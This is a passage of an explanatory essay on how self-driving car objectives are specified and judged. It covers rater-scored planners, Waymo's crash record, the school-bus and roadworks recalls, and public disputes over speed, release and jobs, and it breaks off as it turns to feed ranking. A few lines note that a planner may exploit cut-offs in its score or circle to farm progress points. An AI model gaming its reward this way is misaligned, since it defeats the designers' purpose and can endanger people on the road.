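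The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B, and the right value of B is a matter of judgement. At B = 6 the safe gap falls to 32 metres, but more cars will be able to brake harder than the model assumes. If B is infinite, meaning any car might stop instantly, the gap grows to 65 metres and traffic can no longer flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says the model as a whole also involves judgement, because the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

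The model also limits how a car may drive but doesn't define a good drive. A parked car follows all five rules, so designers need another way to reward useful driving.

### Learning from people's ratings

Designers can ask people to judge examples of driving instead of defining good driving themselves. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 clips of rare situations, such as a scooter rider falling into the road. For some clips, trained raters chose three paths the car could take over the next five seconds and scored each out of 10. They took off 2 points for danger, breaking the law or reacting slowly, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. They could take off more when a path had several faults.

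The ratings still contain weights. Needless braking and an unnecessary lane change together count as much against the car as one safety violation, unless a rater uses discretion to score them differently.

A planner, the software that chooses the car's path, then gets a score for how close its path is to the rated paths. At higher speeds, the planner's path gets a rated path's full score if, after three seconds, it is within 1 metre of that path to the side and 4 metres along the road. Beyond those limits, the score falls tenfold for each further metre to the side or 4 metres along the road, whichever lowers it more. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 would get 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The final score never falls below 4, however dangerous the path is.

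Some designers now train planners directly on this score. Poutine, which was trained by reinforcement learning with the rater score as its reward, scored 7.99, the highest of the six planners that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail. AutoVLA, which learned to stay close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. The two also had different training data, so the choice of reward may not explain the whole gap.

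However, a path with a high score can still be dangerous. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, built their own version of Poutine and compared its paths with an expert driver's in 151 difficult scenes. Its path added at least one danger in 65 per cent of the scenes, and that of another planner, RAP, did so in 51 per cent. Even among the paths with the highest rater scores, 40 per cent added a danger. One reason is that a path can be very close to a good one but slightly nearer to an obstacle.

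The researchers chose hard scenes and counted 32 kinds of problem, including poor driving that was unlikely to hurt anyone, so these figures are not crash rates. Collision dangers appeared in 17 per cent of the scenes for Poutine and 9 per cent for RAP. The three researchers who labelled the scenes gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time. Other annotators were less consistent, mainly because they found it hard to picture the car's movement from a line drawn on an image. They may well have wanted the same thing from the car even though their answers varied.

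Human judgements can also expose faults in older scoring methods. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, asked people whether short clips of human driving were reasonable. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable clip, a standard rule-based score would rank the reasonable one higher only about 58 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. For example, it heavily penalised a driver who crossed into the opposite lane to get round roadworks. The researchers' own system, which uses an AI model to decide which rules apply to a scene before scoring it, reached 79 per cent. The test was hard for the standard score because the researchers had picked clips in which human drivers scored badly under the rules. They have not yet used their system to train a car.

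The new methods have therefore fixed some of the flaws that Knox and colleagues found. Raters can take account of context, slow reactions and needless braking, which many older formulas ignored. But the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that ratings depend on the instructions raters receive, and that a planner may learn to exploit the cut-offs in a score. Averaging scores across scenes can also hide a disastrous one. If a planner's score drops from 8 to 4 in one scene, a gain of 0.04 in each of 100 other scenes makes up for it. A designer who wants no more than one crash per 500,000 km cannot tell from the average whether a planner meets that limit.

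### Recognising a wrong formula

Nobody has written down the whole objective for a car, but agreement on the goal makes mistakes much easier to find. When a designer sees that the formula gives a crash 20 points and a parked car 0, nobody needs to debate whether to change it. If a car stops for a plastic bag, its passengers, its owner and the drivers behind it would all call that a fault. By contrast, if a social media feed promotes political quarrels, its engineers may find that some users consider those posts the most important ones they saw all day.

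Knox and colleagues learned how eight of the research teams had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car drove well enough. The reviewers may have found no catastrophic loopholes, such as a car circling forever to collect points for progress, because the designers would have noticed them and changed the formula.

But trial and error catches only the mistakes that appear during testing. A formula tuned on quiet streets may fail in heavy traffic, and a model trained for longer may find new ways to exploit it. Knox and colleagues recommend changing the main reward only when designers learn something from a test about which outcomes it should measure. Designers can also keep a list of cases with obvious answers, such as the crash and the parked car, and check every new formula against it.

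Such a list is not enough to decide whether to deduct 5 million points or 10 million for a crash, and passengers who like to go fast may give a different answer from people on foot. It also does not help with finding rare failures. If a flaw causes one extra crash every 500,000 km, a team that tests its car for 10,000 km has only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing such a crash.

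## Has better driving software made roads safer?

A large fleet can reveal flaws too rare to show up in testing. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. That is enough to check whether better technology has helped people outside the company, as the thesis predicts for an agreed objective.

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The effect on overall American road safety is still too small to detect, because Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year.

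### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The figures it released in September 2026 cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and include crashes that other drivers caused. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

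| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag goes off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
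| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, who never chose to use Waymo, fell at least as steeply as injury crashes overall, so Waymo has not made its passengers safer at other people's expense.

The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, which the car in front can do least to prevent. A separate study of Waymo's earlier driving, reported by Streetsblog USA (2026), found that its cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, so most of the remaining rear-end crashes are probably other vehicles hitting a Waymo.

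The estimated reduction is based on only three serious crashes. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85 and 99 per cent. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, and a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. This helps to answer another possible objection, that a robotaxi on its way to collect someone has nobody inside to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it.

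### Comparing like with like

Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its own cars in San Francisco have 0.67, which is 90 per cent below the human rate there but only 66 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix. A fair comparison therefore has to cover similar roads. Waymo uses crash and mileage records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot match the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

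The comparison also has to be between crashes of similar severity. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41 per cent of those Waymo reported changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and few people would call the police about such a minor crash.

Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers depends partly on a correction for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, requires companies to report crashes involving their driverless cars. It estimates that human drivers fail to report 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and 32 per cent of those that injure someone. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the missing reports. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage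 would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent.

Crash rates depend on whether you count crashes or crashed vehicles. Police in the United States recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts each of its own cars in a crash has to use the second figure for human drivers, or its cars will look much less safe than they are.

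### A check by insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had sent to NHTSA, and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They assumed yes if an airbag went off, and no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22 per cent of the 736 remaining crashes.

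Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same four cities had 900,509 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own estimate from later driving.

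The researchers used judgement to sort the crashes, but mistakes are unlikely to explain the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. To account for the whole difference, the researchers would have had to wrongly discard 139 crashes, more than twice as many as they kept.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable may explain the San Francisco figure. If police there record fewer minor crashes, human drivers will look safer than they are.

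In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher. But its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Average drivers from the four cities would have had two or three crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less could have changed the result completely. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure excludes crashes without injuries, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier one, but the earlier result now looks like chance.

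All of this evidence is about one company. Other companies do not publish how far their cars drive without a human, so IIHS could count their crashes but not calculate a crash rate.

### More crashes and a lower crash rate

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025, and 186 in 2026 by 5 October (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). Crashes rose because the fleet was driving much further, while the company's crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than 6 in 2026.

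Residents may reasonably care about the total number of crashes in the city, but that total can fall even as Waymo's crashes rise if the service replaces enough human driving. In Los Angeles, Waymo has 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 for human drivers. At those rates, the service would reduce injury crashes as long as it drove less than about 2.9 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced.

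Better software may not account for the whole fall in the crash rate. In 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report many trivial incidents, which would lower the rate even if the cars drove as before. The current rate of six crashes per million miles is also not directly comparable with the 4.06 for human drivers in the IIHS study, because it includes many bumps that human drivers would never report. Of the 186 crashes in the county in 2026, just over 80 per cent caused no apparent injury, and the robotaxi was standing still in 82.

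### The cars that passed stopped school buses

Every American state requires vehicles to stop for a stopped school bus (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo*). The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Waymo's software was designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and put moving out of the way ahead of staying stopped.

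Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date. A Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of a bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a single media report of the incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought there had probably been other such incidents.

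That month, Waymo's engineers noticed that such incidents were becoming more common and traced the fault. They sent a fix to every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

The Austin school district documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that, according to the district, five more incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

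Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. A recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, and the remedy can be a software update the company has already installed. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin again passed a school bus that was loading students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the empty car first stopped for the bus just before eight in the morning. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally while it was loading.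 The investigators have not yet determined the cause, but correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented the assistant's wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the software update had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March, and reports that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential.

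Without that total, outsiders can't tell how well the repair worked. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the period since the update includes most of a school year. If there were 10 incidents a week for nine weeks and then 2.5 a week for 40 school weeks, there would be 90 before the update and 100 after it. Most incidents would have come after the update even though it had cut the weekly rate by three quarters. The repair would still be incomplete, because a car would have broken the law near children in each of those 100 incidents.

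### How far agreement helped

When Waymo's cars passed school buses, the company called it a defect, the regulator called it a safety concern, and the school district wanted it to stop. Because all three agreed that the cars should stop for buses, Waymo's engineers could start looking for the cause without first having to establish that the behaviour was wrong. That agreement did not settle whether to keep the cars off the road at school times, which was a harder question because it meant weighing safety against the service.

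Agreement also did not ensure that anyone would notice the fault. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks why Waymo had not found and fixed it before the public complaints began. Part of the answer, according to Waymo's filing, is that the behaviour was new and that the company's monitoring did record it in September. But the Austin district also had independent evidence from cameras on its buses, which film any vehicle that passes the stop arm. The response was therefore quick partly because the fault was easy to measure.

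Waymo went through a similar process with freeway roadworks in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed some of its operations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and had updated all of them by 29 June. One cause was again that the software prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of the roadworks. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides little evidence of how safely the cars drive on freeways.

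### Standards in law

Traffic law had already settled what a car should do at a school bus. The Texas Transportation Code requires drivers to stop and remain stopped, whether or not a child is in the road. Police could therefore issue citations, and NHTSA could investigate, before anyone was hurt. Everyone could also judge the repair by the same test, because a car that leaves early breaks the rule even if its software correctly predicted that nobody would step out.

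No list of rules can cover every situation, so the law also needs a general standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts were already familiar with this idea, because the offence of careless driving means driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

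This is a higher standard than the average human driver, which is the benchmark in the crash statistics. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as well as people like the five who drove past the school bus in Austin. A car could have far fewer crashes than the average driver and still be worse than a careful one. In other research, Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. It cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

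The British Act also allows for imperfect vehicles. To count as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel with an "acceptably low" risk of committing a traffic offence, and ministers have to decide how low that is.

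## Where do people disagree about self-driving cars?

People who all want to avoid crashes can still disagree about how much risk a faster journey is worth, so British ministers have to decide what counts as "acceptably low". People also disagree about how much proof of safety a company needs before it puts its cars on the road, and about whether the cars belong in their city at all.

### Speed, comfort and other people's risk

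Tesla's Full Self-Driving system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. Owners could set its top speed until 2025, when Tesla replaced that setting with five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each profile controls the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. Some owners complain that the Standard profile is too fast, while others find that even Mad Max sometimes drives below the speed limit. Tesla does not plan to restore the old setting and instead wants to train the car to suit the people inside it.

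People outside the car may want something else. When a Belgian road safety group tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving around Brussels, the system broke the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists where the law forbids it (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*).

A car that drives through such a zone at 40 km/h instead of 30 saves its passenger 30 seconds per kilometre. If a child steps out and the car brakes, it will still be doing about 26 km/h at the point where a car travelling at 30 would have stopped. The child bears most of the extra risk from a speed that benefits the passenger.

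NHTSA asked Tesla about its Mad Max driving mode in October 2025, after drivers said on social media that it could exceed speed limits. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the regulator holds the human driver fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. An owner may therefore decide that arriving sooner is worth an occasional fine, but the child has no say in it.

Waymo's passengers don't drive, so the company has to choose a driving style. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes its effort to make the cars "confidently assertive". Waymo's Chris Ludwick said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the service needed the change to grow in San Francisco. One regular passenger, who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck, now finds them at least as agile as Uber drivers. A pedestrian preferred the old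 style, after being startled by a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front bumper. Waymo's injury rate is still far below that of human drivers, but its published totals combine driving from before and after the change, so we can't tell from them whether assertiveness made the cars more dangerous.

Governments put dollar values on trade-offs like these. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) cites the US Department of Transportation, which valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of travel time at $13.30. In the earlier example, a 20-minute trip has one injury crash per million trips, and a 25-minute trip has one per two million. Over two million trips, the slower option prevents one injury crash and adds about 167,000 hours of travel, worth $2.2 million. By these values, the delay is worthwhile if the crash would have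 killed someone, but not if it would have broken a wrist. Someone who walks everywhere might still prefer the slower cars, because other people would lose the time.

A self-driving car can also move risk from one person to another. Goodall describes a patent in which a self-driving car travelling between a large truck and a small car moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less harm. This may reduce total harm, but over millions of miles small-car drivers would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without any of them having agreed to it.

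People can agree that a car broke a traffic law and still disagree about whether it drove badly. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists about a car stuck behind a cyclist. The passenger will be on time for an important meeting if the car keeps its current speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids overtaking. The specialists consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the law. Ludwick defends crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, because drivers also have a duty not to obstruct traffic.

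Suryana and colleagues contrast such cases with the standard tests for self-driving cars, such as another vehicle suddenly cutting in. They call those tests ethically straightforward because everyone benefits if the car avoids the collision. Better technology can make some of the harder cases easy. A car that detects things further ahead may be able to pass a cyclist sooner while leaving more room, which suits both the cyclist and the passenger. But someone still has to choose how much of the improvement should go toward speed and how much toward safety.

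### How safe is safe enough?

The argument for releasing self-driving cars early is that human drivers keep hurting people while the cars are delayed. Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury over its first 270 million driverless miles, which matches the gap in injury crashes between its cars and human drivers. If regulators had kept the cars off the road and people had made the same trips with human drivers, most of those injuries would probably have happened.

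Nobody had that record when the first driverless cars went into service. Getting proof from test drives could take billions of miles, but releasing a large fleet without good evidence is risky. Suppose a new car has injury crashes at three times the human rate of 3.77 per million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles before anyone finds out would cause about 8 extra injury crashes, and one that drives 100 million miles would cause about 750. This favours a gradual release, in which a company adds cars only as the evidence improves.

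Crashes by early self-driving cars could also delay better ones. In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year, and robotaxis could take over half the driving. A car that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers is ready now, and one that is 80 per cent safer will be ready in five years. Releasing the first car now would save 10 lives a year, or 50 before the better car arrives. But if its crashes provoked a ban that kept the better car off the road for two years, 80 lives would be lost, because the better car would save 40 a year. With these figures, early release saves more lives on average unless the chance of such a ban is above 62.5 per cent. People can therefore disagree about early release because they disagree about a factual question, how likely a ban is.

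People may also disagree about who should bear the risk. Even if a new car reduces total deaths, some of the people it kills would have lived if humans had kept driving. Someone who counts only total deaths will release the car as soon as it is slightly safer than the average driver, while someone who thinks a company needs a stronger justification for imposing a new danger on strangers will want a larger improvement first. But waiting also puts pedestrians at risk, because human drivers hit them too.

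In November 2026, California's regulators had to decide how much danger to tolerate from self-driving cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo emphasised that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, while the department pointed out that Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrective action.

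Waymo agreed that its cars had a fault. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that the company stopped using freeways across the country and issued a recall. Regulators still had to decide whether the cars could stay on freeways during the repairs, and they did so without waiting for someone to get hurt.

### Choosing whom to save

When many people think about the ethics of self-driving cars, they first imagine a crash in which the car cannot save everyone. The idea comes from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the best-known version, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one.

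*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to study how people think self-driving cars should act in unavoidable crashes. In each session, users saw 13 crashes and chose between two outcomes for each, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or three passengers. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

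The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. If every choice had been between a young person and an old one, about 74.5 per cent of decisions would have favoured the young person, and two randomly chosen decisions would have conflicted 38 per cent of the time. Some of that conflict would come from other differences between the scenarios.

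Awad and colleagues also compared 130 countries and found three broad groups. The preference for saving the young was weaker in an "Eastern" group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" group made up largely of Latin American countries. Public preferences also conflicted with official advice from a German ethics commission, which said in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by age. The players chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries.

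People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. When the psychologists Bigman and Gray offered people the option of treating children and elderly people equally, about 80 per cent took it. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues object that the other two options mentioned killing and this one did not. In Bigman and Gray's second study, which used less favourable wording, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

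Awad and colleagues also let players state their preferences directly by moving sliders. Among 585,531 players, most stated preferences matched those from the game, including the preference for saving younger people. But players whose choices had favoured people of high social status tended to say that status should not count. The sliders started at positions based on each player's earlier choices, which may have made the two sets of answers look more consistent than they were.

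Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found a different kind of conflict in six online surveys of Americans, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 people, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

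In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding in a self-driving car with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they would be to buy it on a scale from 1 to 100. The median answer was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers, and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. People thought the second kind of car was more moral, and were happy for others to buy it.

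Most of these people agreed about which outcome was better, so the problem was mainly their incentives. Each person is safer if everyone else buys a self-sacrificing car, but safer still in a car that protects its own passengers. A law could require all cars to minimise deaths, but in the last survey, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 with such a law and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it made people slower to adopt safer cars. The survey recorded people's intentions about cars that nobody could yet buy, so it is weak evidence about actual sales. Tesla's faster driving profiles create a milder version of the same conflict, since an owner may enjoy using the fast Mad Max profile but want the neighbours to use the slower Sloth profile.

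### Why forced choices are a poor guide to design

A real car cannot predict with certainty who will die in a crash. Goodall gives the example of a car that estimates a 90 per cent chance that it has detected a pedestrian, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear. If the 70 per cent applies only when the pedestrian is real, there is a 63 per cent chance that someone will run out and a 2 per cent chance that swerving will put the car in another vehicle's way. The car can also brake, slow down or move over slightly, instead of choosing between two certain deaths.

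Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that the least risky response to a trolley problem on the road is always to brake in a straight line. Tyres have limited grip, so swerving leaves less for braking. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023), a survey that added time pressure and a third option produced different answers from the usual two-way choice.

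In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects the claim that trolley problems are irrelevant because they will never happen. Bonnefon and colleagues likewise argue that with millions of cars on the road, unlikely events will occur, and programmers need a rule for them. But engineers can learn little about the rest of the car's driving from a rule that matters in one crash in a million.

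Goodall would rather treat driving as risk management, in which the software multiplies how bad each outcome is by its probability. One example comes from a Google patent. A car is waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and could move into the left lane to see better. These are some of the risks of moving:

| Bad event | How bad | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
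| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs out | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses useful information from its camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

The penalties add up to 8, so the car should move if seeing the light is worth more than that. The patent's numbers are only examples, but any real system of this kind needs such numbers. Here, the small risk to a pedestrian counts as much as the risk of losing the camera's view. If the public thought hitting a pedestrian was ten times worse than the patent assumes, the total would rise to 17, and the car might stay where it was.

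Risk management therefore replaces a rare, dramatic choice with many small ones, which people can also disagree about. According to *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases treat design as a purely moral problem when it needs a political solution. A society has to agree on laws for the cars even if its members never agree on a moral theory.

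### Jobs, traffic and the right to refuse

Some objections to self-driving cars would remain even if the cars never crashed. Landymore (2026) reports in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says Waymo is reducing its members' pay. Passengers may welcome the same competition if it lowers fares.

In 2026, Minneapolis council members proposed requiring a human monitor in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. They cited safety and possible job losses among Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). Companies would have had to pay the monitors at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, and on 15 October the council failed to override the veto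 (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026).

Better crash data would settle only part of this dispute. A council member worried about safety might drop the proposal if Waymo's cars proved safe enough in Minneapolis. A member worried about jobs would have more reason to support it, because safe and reliable robotaxis would compete more strongly with human drivers.

Congestion raises a similar problem. Suppose someone replaces a 10 km trip in their own car with a robotaxi that drives 4 km empty to collect them. The trip adds 14 km of traffic instead of 10, however well the robotaxi drives. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, nearly all of the 14 km is extra traffic, and the bus company loses a fare. If it loses enough fares, it could cut the service, which would hurt people who can't afford a robotaxi. Other people would welcome a reliable ride home at night from a place with no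 buses. Measuring how well the cars drive can't settle whose interests should come first.

People also disagree about who should set the rules for self-driving cars. In September 2026, San Diego's city council passed a resolution calling for local control over them (The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) reports that the council also wanted more safeguards, after months of headlines about driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews. Local control lets residents decide what happens on their streets. But a company serving a whole region may then face different rules in each town, and a city could keep out cars that would have made its roads safer.

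### Which parts of the thesis survive

Nearly everyone recognises a failure when a self-driving car crashes or drives into roadworks. People agree less about driving style. A passenger may see a quick start at a crossing as good driving, while the pedestrian sees it as a threat.

The second claim, that better optimisation benefits nearly everyone, depends on how a company uses the improvement. If a car learns to react faster, its designers can have it keep the same distance from pedestrians and crash less often, which can benefit people both inside and outside the car. Or they can let it drive closer and faster at the same level of risk, which benefits only the passenger.

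The third claim, that technical work turns into social benefit, holds for injuries but not for the role of robotaxis in a city. Better driving software may make an Uber driver in Atlanta less likely to die on the road but also more likely to lose work.

Even so, a city can respond to many of these disputes without changing how the cars drive. It could tax empty trips, limit the number of robotaxis or pay to retrain drivers, while engineers continue to reduce crashes. Disputes about speed are harder to separate from the engineering, because every car's software has to balance the passenger's time against other people's safety.

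## What does a feed-ranking system maximise?

Feed-ranking software has to make trade-offs too, between likes, replies, reposts and other reactions. It usually scores each post with a weighted sum of predicted actions, as X does:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Here P is the predicted probability of each action and w is the weight the company gives it. Unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, have negative weights.

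### Two posts and one weight

Suppose post A is a friend's holiday photo and post B is a neighbour's complaint about parking charges. The user has a 10 per cent chance of liking A and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For B, both chances are 3 per cent. If a like counts for 1 point, the order depends on how much a reply counts for:

| Points for a reply | Score of post A | Score of post B | Which comes first? |
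|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 | A |
| 3.5 | 0.10 + 0.035 = 0.135 | 0.03 + 0.105 = 0.135 | Tie |
| 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.33 | B |

Suppose the predictions are perfect. Of every 1,000 users like this one, exactly 100 would like the photo and 10 would reply to it, while 30 would like the complaint and 30 would reply. The company still couldn't work out from these figures whether a reply should count for 1 point or 10. Someone who thinks a social network is for getting people to talk will choose a high weight, while someone who has watched neighbours insult each other over parking may choose a low one.

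Data can help set the weights only once the company has picked a further goal. For example, the company could test many combinations of weights and keep the one that brings the most users back the following month. People could still disagree about whether that is the right goal, and better predictions would not settle the disagreement.

### Facebook's points for conversation

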